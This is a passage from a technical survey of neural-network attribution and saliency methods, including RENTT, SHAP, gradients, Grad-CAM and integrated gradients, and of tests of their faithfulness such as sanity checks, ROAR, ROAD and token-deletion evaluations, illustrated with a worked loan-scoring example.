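They therefore reduce each tree to attributions, numbers that measure each feature's share in an output. The linear function at an input's leaf gives every feature a weight, which Monke and colleagues call its effect. A feature's contribution is its effect times its value. For the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5), income has an effect of 0 and a contribution of 0, and savings has an effect of 4 and a contribution of 2. Adding the contributions to the function's constant, −1, gives the score of 1.

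Monke and colleagues treated these contributions as the ground truth and compared three common methods with them. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide the difference between the output and the average output among the features. BreakDown sets the features to their actual values one after another and records how the average output changes. The researchers measured disagreement between two methods as the typical difference between their attributions, divided by the average size of the attributions. The three methods differed from RENTT by 153 to 549 percent when the network predicted a number and by 1,696 to 10,379 percent when it predicted a class. When the network predicted a class, the three methods differed from one another by at most 496 percent.

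These figures are weaker evidence against the common methods than they seem, because the methods measure different things. In the lending network, two correct answers can differ widely. If income and savings are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across applicants, the average score is 0.33. Fixing income at 0.9 raises the average to 0.98, and then fixing savings at 0.5 raises it to 1. In the opposite order, fixing savings raises it to 0.5 and then fixing income raises it to 1. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 0.57 to income and 0.09 to savings, while RENTT attributes 0 to income and 2 to savings. SHAP's answer is reasonable because this applicant has a high income and average savings compared with other applicants. RENTT's answer correctly describes the linear function that applies to this applicant, but, like the gradient, it makes income look irrelevant even though no applicant gets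 a loan without enough of it.

Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several meanings and that the methods start from different baselines. For the absolute-value network, SHAP and BreakDown differed from RENTT only by a constant of 0.5, because they use a different baseline. But baselines don't explain every difference. When they averaged attributions over whole datasets, two related methods ranked the features much as RENTT did on five of eight datasets but showed no clear agreement with it on the other three.

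Monke and colleagues also applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to both the networks and the equivalent trees. These methods use only a model's outputs, so the results for a network and its tree should match apart from random sampling. BreakDown's attributions usually differed by less than 5 percent in the regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, but by more than 200 percent on three classification datasets. Monke and colleagues regard this mismatch as a failing of the attribution methods. The trees may be partly responsible, since the methods test artificial combinations of feature values, and some of these could fall into branches that RENTT never built.

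### Giving up some exactness on purpose

In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) train soft trees to decide when to repair a bridge, and simplify them until a person can read them. During training they gradually push each node's probabilities toward 0 or 1, which has the same effect as raising β, and at the end they replace each probability with a yes-or-no test. They also penalize the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights toward zero. A node with one remaining weight becomes an axis-aligned test, and a node with none drops out of the tree. Finally, they delete branches that no input can reach because their conditions contradict each other, such as a branch that requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 below one that requires x1 + x2 > 5.

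*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) instead sets a fixed limit of five features per node, chosen from 156 summary features. Its tree copies strategies computed by a game solver, but less accurately than versions whose nodes use all the features, because it loses many small corrections. The researchers accept the lower accuracy so that the five features displayed at a node are the only ones it uses. Displaying only the five largest weights at each node of a denser tree would look just as simple, but the other 151 features could still change the decision.

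## What gradient saliency maps compute

The linear function that RENTT stores in each leaf consists of the network's input gradient and a constant. A computer can calculate this gradient directly from the network in a single pass, even when the tree would be far too large to build. Saliency maps are based on this calculation. Researchers developed the best-known versions for image classifiers between 2013 and 2017.

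### From a class score to a picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a network on 1.2 million photographs to recognize 1,000 classes. For an image I and a class c, such as "dog", the network produces a logit S_c(I). If the logit were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the weights would show directly how much each pixel matters. A deep network is not that simple, but close to a particular image I₀ a weighted sum can approximate it:

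S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The vector w is the input gradient, with one entry for each pixel value. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds all the entries in one pass from the logit back to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's weights. A ReLU passes the gradient through unchanged if it is on and sets it to zero if it is off.

To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of every entry. A colour pixel has three entries, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest:

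M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|

A pixel with entries 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 therefore gets a brightness of 0.7. Small changes to the brightest pixels would affect the logit most. But absolute values don't show whether a change would raise or lower the logit, so *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) leaves these maps out of its comparison of methods.

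The bright pixels often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained their network without labels for object positions. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which was trained on positions.

The approximation is reliable only near I₀, because it is a first-order Taylor expansion, which uses the function's slope at I₀ and ignores changes in that slope. In a ReLU network, it is exact until a unit switches on or off. If income falls to 0.2 for the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5), the approximation still gives a score of 1, but the network's actual score is −0.2.

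### Sensitivity and contribution

A feature can have a small gradient and still account for most of the output. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x1 + 10x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as one in the first. But for someone with 1,000 dollars in the first and 50 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 dollars and the second 500.

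Gradient × input measures contributions of this kind. It gives feature i the attribution

x_i × ∂S_c/∂x_i

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For the loan applicant, it gives 0 to income and 2 to savings, the same contributions as RENTT. The estimate is right for savings but wrong for income, since setting either one alone to zero lowers the score from 1 to −1.

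Multiplying by the input also makes the maps sharper, but part of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that an edge in the photograph can appear in the product even if the gradient has no edge there. Pixels with a value of zero are also always zero in the product. If zero stands for black, the map will not highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognizes the ball correctly.

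### Where the function is flat

Neither the gradient nor gradient × input works where the output has stopped responding to a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the gradient is 0 and gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. It could occur in an image classifier when a photograph contains so much evidence for "dog" that slightly changing any one feature leaves the logit unchanged. The most important features could then be dark on the map.

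### Noise

Gradient maps also look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that these pixels may be central to the network's decision, or that the gradient may fluctuate so rapidly that its value at a single point means little. To support the second explanation, they gradually added imperceptible noise to a photograph. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at one pixel changed considerably.

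Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the image:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ M_c(x + ε), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

Each copy gets its own random noise ε, whose standard deviation σ works best at about 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images by eye and found the smoothed maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the network.

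In the lending network, SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 softens the jump in the gradient between (0.51, 0.5) and (0.49, 0.5). It gives about (1.9, 2.1) and (2.1, 1.9) instead of (0, 4) and (4, 0), which better reflects how similar the two applicants are. But at (0.9, 0.5) it gives about (0.01, 3.99), because almost none of the noisy copies have an income below their savings. SmoothGrad also doesn't solve saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach the part of the function that isn't flat.

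Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, trace much of the noise to the abrupt switching of ReLUs. They trained otherwise identical networks with either ReLUs or a rounded version of them, and measured how finely the brightness of the gradient maps varied. On a subset of ImageNet, the measure was 0.390 for the ReLU network and 0.202 for the rounded one. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's value only to 0.286. At least some of the noise therefore accurately shows how a ReLU network responds to tiny changes in its input, and smoothing hides this.

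### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by altering the backward pass. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted to see which parts of an image activate a unit deep in the network. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU that is off. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative. If R is the signal arriving from the layer above and z is the ReLU's input, the signal that continues downward is

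R if z > 0 and R > 0, and 0 otherwise

This removes the influence of units that would lower the activation of interest. Springenberg and colleagues note that the result is not a true gradient.

In the lending network, f = 4x1 − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1, guided backpropagation and the gradient highlight different inputs. The backward signal that reaches the ReLU is −4, so guided backpropagation blocks it. Only the direct path from income remains, and the result at (0.9, 0.5) is (4, 0), while the gradient is (0, 4). An engineer could also build the same function as 4x2 − 4 ReLU(x2 − x1) − 1, and guided backpropagation would then give (0, 4). Its output therefore depends on how the engineer wrote the network, even when every applicant gets the same score.

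Another weakness of guided backpropagation is that it can produce nearly the same map for different classes when an image contains several objects. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that, for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "boxer", a breed of dog, looked almost the same as the map for "tiger cat". They designed Grad-CAM to show which region supports a particular class.

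Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer contains a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly a learned pattern, such as part of an object, occurs at each position. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the logit y^c over all Z positions of feature map A^k, which gives the map a weight:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

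L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and has a weight of 0.5 for "tiger cat", while another responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −0.3. A position where the responses are 4 and 2 gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A position with no stripes and an ear response of 2 would get −0.6, which is set to 0 because it is negative. The gradient affects only the weights, so the location information comes from the feature maps.

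The Grad-CAM map is a grid of 14 × 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly studied, and they enlarged it to the size of the image. It can show where the cat is but not which details led to the prediction "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiplied the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. This map shows the stripes and pointed ears, but it also contains guided backpropagation's altered signal.

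### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues addressed saturation by adding up gradients on the way to the input as well as at the input itself. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the input x. The attribution of feature i is the distance it travels times its average gradient along the line:

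IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from baseline to input and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

That match is an instance of completeness. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline:

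Σ_i IG_i(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the right value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check the sum and add points if it is too far from that value.

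Every point on the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5) has the form (0.9α, 0.5α). Savings are smaller than income everywhere past the baseline, so the gradient there is (0, 4). The attributions are 0.9 × 0 = 0 for income and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for savings. Their sum, 2, equals the rise in the score from −1 to 1.

Yet the lender would refuse this applicant if income fell to 0.25, so an attribution of 0 doesn't mean that income could fall without changing the decision. Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the whole change in the score, but not that each feature's attribution equals the effect of changing that feature alone.

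Occlusion, a cruder method that Ancona and colleagues use as a benchmark, does better here. It sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the score falls. It gives 2 to income and 2 to savings, correctly showing that the loan depends on both. These attributions add up to 4, twice the actual change, because removing either feature alone produces the whole change. A complete method could not report both effects in full, since its attributions must add up to the actual change.

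Completeness doesn't determine a single way to divide credit among the features either. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley-Shubik, a method from economics that, like SHAP, averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 the entire output of 1, while Shapley-Shubik gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result "seems somewhat subjective". For the loan applicant, Shapley-Shubik would give 1 to income and 1 to savings.

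Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that later proofs derive the same method from other sets of requirements, which strengthens the case for it. It also notes that each proof fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. The proofs are a good reason to choose integrated gradients over other single-path methods, but they don't show that a single path is the right way to explain a decision.

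Two related methods avoid evaluating many points. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT multiplies x_i − x′_i by a modified gradient. At each ReLU, it replaces the slope with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the saturated example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5 and x again receives 1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backward, dividing it among units in proportion to their contributions. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP equals gradient × input in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP, unlike integrated gradients, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

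### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explains the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained. The table gives the attributions for the same applicant, whose score is 1, with each of five baselines.

| Baseline (income, savings) | Score at baseline | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
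| (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 2.57 | −0.57 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| (0.25, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.25) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row satisfies completeness. Savings count in the applicant's favour when the comparison is with someone who has nothing, and against them when it is with someone who has the maximum of both.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the output. The last two baselines both score zero, but with one, all the credit goes to income, and with the other, it all goes to savings. A score near zero is not enough in image recognition either. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration. The baseline should therefore also contain no signal.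 Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for image recognition and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation.

Even a black baseline affects which pixels get credit. A pixel that is black in the photograph doesn't change along the line, so its attribution is always zero, and the black ball remains invisible. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise would also contain no object, but note that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, which is an argument about appearance. For a loan application, it is unclear what "no signal" would mean, because an income of zero is strong evidence against the applicant.

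Another option is to average over many baselines, as in *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024). The attributions then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. If the baselines are the evenly spread applicants from the SHAP example, whose average score is 0.33, this applicant's attributions add up to 0.67. Averaging makes the result depend less on one arbitrary point, but the analyst still has to choose which population of applicants to compare with.

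### Methods still in use

Most of these methods are about a decade old, but researchers still work with them. In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues compared raw gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, and described Grad-CAM as widely used. They applied most of these methods to both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

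Raw gradients also have a newer use in training. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) study training that penalizes a network when its explanation highlights the wrong part of an image. They name input gradients and Grad-CAM as prominent choices for the explanation, and use the raw gradient in their own experiments. Both papers are research on image classifiers, so they are weak evidence about which methods companies or hospitals rely on.

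## Tests of whether saliency maps are faithful

Different saliency methods often highlight different parts of the same image, and there is no known correct map to check them against. Researchers therefore test the methods indirectly, either by changing the network to see whether the map changes too, or by deleting the pixels the map marks to see whether the network's performance drops.

### Randomizing the network

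In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector's outline of a bird could easily pass for an explanation of why a network recognized the bird, although the detector has no access to any network. They proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

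The first test compares the map for a trained network with the map for the same network after its weights have been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on until every layer was random. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact. A network with random weights cannot recognize objects such as birds, so a map that reflects what the trained network learned should change substantially.

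The other test uses a network trained on shuffled labels, so an image of a 0 might be labeled 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to memorize more than 95 percent of the labels, but on new images the networks did no better than guessing. If the map for a 0 looks the same for one of these networks as for a network trained on the correct labels, the map cannot be showing what identifies the image as a 0.

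Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on Inception v3, a large classifier of photographs, and on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing. The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map changed somewhat but still gave positive relevance to most of the digit.

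The bird was still recognizable in the maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions had changed. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 5, −4, 3 and −2, and randomization turns them into −5, −4, −3 and 2. A picture of the absolute values would look the same. Adebayo and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomization, which is 1 if they put the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

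The bird remains visible because these methods multiply gradients by the image. A linear model with random weights has a gradient map of white noise, but multiplying that noise by the image gives a noisy copy of the image. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, whose black backgrounds stay dark whatever the weights are.

Even without this multiplication, an untrained network can produce a map that looks like an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it, so the architecture and the image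 produce an outline without any training.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results depend on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and if they do, a faithful method should mark it for both. The maps would then be similar because of the images, and their similarity would not show whether the method is faithful.

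To separate the two, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99 percent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and both maps differed from those of a random network. They got a similar result with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. So guided backpropagation responds to training in some tasks.

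This evidence consists mainly of example maps, and it does not help an engineer classifying ordinary photos, where guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both the raw gradient and guided backpropagation pass it on their tasks.

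The choice of similarity measure matters too. One of the measures that Adebayo and colleagues used was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. With variances of 0.05 and a C of 0.0009, the factor is then only 0.009. A method that ignored the network and returned random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Raw gradients are noisy, so their good result may partly reflect noise. Randomization may even add to it, since *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*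 (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so the lake should be dark in the maps from both before and after randomization. Many image networks have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would overstate how much the network had changed.

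For comparison, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-rated regions in each of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's prediction fell on average. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The randomization tests gave the opposite result, but Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test also has weaknesses.

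The argument about lower layers is weak once every layer is random, and guided backpropagation also failed in that case. Binder and colleagues don't dispute that changing a network should change its explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the creators of integrated gradients, who found that their method passes if the comparison keeps the signs. That agrees with the signed correlations of Adebayo and colleagues, but it is little help to someone looking at a map of absolute values.

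Passing the sanity checks is weak evidence that a saliency method is faithful, because researchers can design a method to pass them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input so that the structure of the image largely disappears from the map when the network's weights are random. This removes a misleading feature of the maps, but it doesn't show that they mark the pixels the trained network relies on.

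### Deleting the marked pixels

A deletion test checks more directly whether the network relies on the pixels a map marks. Researchers rank the pixels by attribution, replace the highest-ranked ones with a neutral value such as grey, and measure how much the network's accuracy or confidence falls. If the map is faithful, performance should fall faster than when they replace pixels at random.

A map can do well on this test and still be incomplete. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero marks only savings for the loan applicant at (0.9, 0.5). The map would pass because the test doesn't include deleting income, which would lower the score just as much.

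A more serious problem is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may fail for that reason. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with a ResNet-50, a common image network, which reached 76.68 percent accuracy after training on ImageNet photographs. When they deleted a random 90 percent of the pixels from the test images, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on images with 90 percent of the pixels missing reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network could not use it in that form.

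Their solution, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), includes this retraining in the test. It has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts as a better score for the saliency method.

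Hooker and colleagues first checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until they had deleted all 12 useless features and began to remove the informative ones.

They then tested 18 methods and variants on photographs of objects, birds and food, training five networks for each condition. Raw gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random deletion at every level, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad was no improvement, although its maps look cleaner. Two of its variants did far better than random deletion. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

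*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Deleting the pixels marked by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation didn't reduce accuracy until 70 percent of the pixels were gone, whereas deleting those marked by Grad-CAM did reduce accuracy.

These results are less damaging to the gradient methods than they appear, because ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network recognizes a species of bird only by its beak, and the map correctly marks the beak. After the beak is deleted, a new network can learn to use the feathers and be just as accurate, so the map would score poorly despite being correct. Hooker and colleagues recognize that redundant information can hide a loss, so they delete different fractions of the pixels.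 A sudden drop in accuracy would then show where the last redundant copy disappears.

### The shape of the deleted area

ROAR scores also depend on whether the deleted pixels are scattered or close together. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of the pixels from photographs of birds without using a saliency map. The retrained network was 71 percent accurate when they deleted pixels at random, but accuracy was only 28 percent when they deleted a random rectangle of the same area. A rectangle can hide a bird's whole head, while scattered gaps leave the surrounding detail visible.

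Blurring a saliency map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion, though some of the differences were small. Blurring makes the marked areas more compact, but it cannot add information about the network because it uses only the map itself. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports the same effect, with smoothing bringing one of its own maps level with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's good scores may be partly due to smoothness, since its map is an enlarged coarse grid.

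Song and colleagues use a two-pixel image to show how poorly a ROAR score can reflect faithfulness. In their example, the label always equals the first pixel, but some networks rely on the first pixel and others on the second. If a map correctly marks the pixel each network uses, deleting the marked pixel removes the label information only for networks that use the first. A map that always marks the first pixel contains no information about the network, but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting that pixel always removes the label information.

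The experiments with blurring don't show that ordinary ROAR scores are this misleading. A blurred map contains no more information than the original, but it may still show the important regions better, just as averaging noisy measurements can improve an estimate. Song and colleagues conclude only that a better score is not, by itself, evidence that a map contains more information about the model.

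The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, deleting them leaves a grey silhouette that the retrained network can learn to recognize. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, addressed this with Remove and Debias (ROAD), which replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the silhouette hard to detect. The altered images also look more natural, so ROAD can test the original network without retraining. But compact areas still have an advantage under ROAD. In Song and colleagues' experiments, blurring improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

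### Breast scans in 2026

The replacement value can determine whether a saliency method appears to work. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches from 116 test scans in order of attribution, 5 percent at a time, and recorded the network's confidence. The table shows the area under the confidence curve, roughly the average confidence during deletion, where lower is better.

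| Order of deletion | Black | Lowest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights that a transformer uses to pass information between patches. Attention masking removes a patch from the transformer's calculation, so it needs no replacement value.

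With black patches, all three methods scored about the same as random deletion. The black value was far outside the range of real scans, and Poolpol and colleagues suggest that this disrupted the network wherever the patches were. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random deletion, so a hospital that tested only with black patches would have rejected maps that a better test supports.

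Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the best method changes with the replacement value. The evidence for this is weaker, because although Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks, their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The study also covers only one network, which classified just 57 percent of the test scans correctly. The results may not carry over to better networks, although faithfulness can still be tested on this one, since a map can correctly show what a poor network relies on.

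In Poolpol and colleagues' malignant example, all the maps for the malignant class highlight the lesion. A doctor would probably find them equally convincing, although the methods' scores with attention masking differ considerably.

### Attribution in language models

Evaluations of language models face the same difficulty with deleted words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, scored attributions for seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 percent of tokens (words or parts of words) with the highest attributions and measured how much of the original prediction survived:

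retention = (score with kept tokens − score with empty input) / (score with full input − score with empty input)

In one example, a model gives a film review a score of 0.78 for "positive", compared with 0.50 for an empty input. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the score is 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 79 percent. If random words from other reviews replace the removed words, the score is 0.61 and the retention is 39 percent.

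For each input, Basu and Chakraborty compared the chosen tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so random attribution would score about 50 percent. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the attention weights of Meta's Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 percent if the other tokens were deleted but 42.6 percent if they were replaced with words from other examples. Gradient attributions scored 83.7 and 83.4 percent, so attention ranked slightly above gradients in the deletion test but far below them in the replacement test.

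That was the most extreme case. Basu and Chakraborty counted a win rate above 55 percent as evidence of faithfulness, and whether attention met that threshold depended on the method of removal in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. Deletion usually gave higher win rates for short texts, while replacement did so for most models on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80 percent of a long review leaves very unnatural text. For another model, Qwen 2.5, the two methods gave nearly equal win rates on the sentence task, 77.3 and 77.5 percent, and this agreement is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

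Comparing with random sets also showed that the attributions did worse than random choice in 18 of 56 settings with deletion, which a raw score would not have shown. Most of these were gradient attributions, which often gave the highest values to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a". Agreement with human judgment didn't help to identify the faithful attributions, since the win rate in the three models had almost no correlation with how well the chosen tokens matched the words people had marked as important.

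Some faithfulness scores also depend on how much text the test keeps. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a test that keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution (between 0 and 1). If one method's attributions average 0.4 and another's 0.1, the test keeps four times as much text for the first method, on average. The model's prediction is then likely to change less, even if the first method chose the tokens badly.

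On film reviews, random attributions kept about 80 words on average, while most established methods kept about 20 or fewer. Random attributions scored 0.132 for preserving the prediction, and the best established method scored 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method scored higher than random, at 0.138, and it kept about 62 words.

To make the comparison fair, they raise every attribution to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

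(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

where s_1 to s_m are the attributions of the m tokens. Squaring attributions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 and keeps their order. With the amount of text controlled in this way, random attribution had the worst average score for preserving the prediction in both of the main models they tested. But in the complementary test, which removes the important tokens and measures how much the output changes, it still beat at least two established methods for each model. Huang and Chan's own method had the best average there, though it would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the method confirmed it.

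Researchers comparing attributions in language models should keep the same amount of text for each attribution, try more than one way of removing the rest, and include a random baseline.

### Changing the gradient without changing the probabilities

A map can also fail because of the quantity it differentiates. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier with several classes usually converts its logits f_i(x) into probabilities with the softmax function:

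p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Suppose we add the same function g(x) to every logit. Each exponential is then multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels:

exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(g) exp(f_i) / (exp(g) Σ_j exp(f_j)) = p_i

The probabilities are the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit has changed:

∇(f_i + g) = ∇f_i + ∇g

Since g can be any differentiable function, two networks with identical probabilities everywhere can have completely different gradient maps.

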